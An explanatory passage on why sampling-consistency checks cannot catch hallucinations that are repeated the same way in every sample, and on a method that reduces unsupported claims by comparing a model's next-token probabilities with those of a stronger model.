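Suppose that every sample of Freeman's biography gave his birth year as 1955, and nothing else in the text conflicted with it. The samples would be the same whether or not that year was correct, so a check that uses only those samples must give the same result in both cases and be wrong in one of them. Better embeddings or a perfect NLI classifier wouldn't change this. *Mycelium* (2026), a study of hallucination detectors, describes consistency as "only an indirect proxy for factual support".

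The bakery problem is different because its text and the rules of arithmetic determine the answer. For a self-contained problem like this, a stronger check, such as a program that does the calculation, can be enough. To check a claim about the world, a program needs a source that doesn't depend on the model's own text, such as a document or a measurement.

Another model can provide some of that evidence. As each model wrote, Chakrabarti compared its next-token probabilities with those of a stronger model. Where the two sets of probabilities diverged sharply, the program reduced the chance of tokens with unusually large differences. Across six models, the share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35–74%, as judged by web searches. The method needs a stronger model that doesn't make the same mistakes, which is hardest to find for the most capable models.
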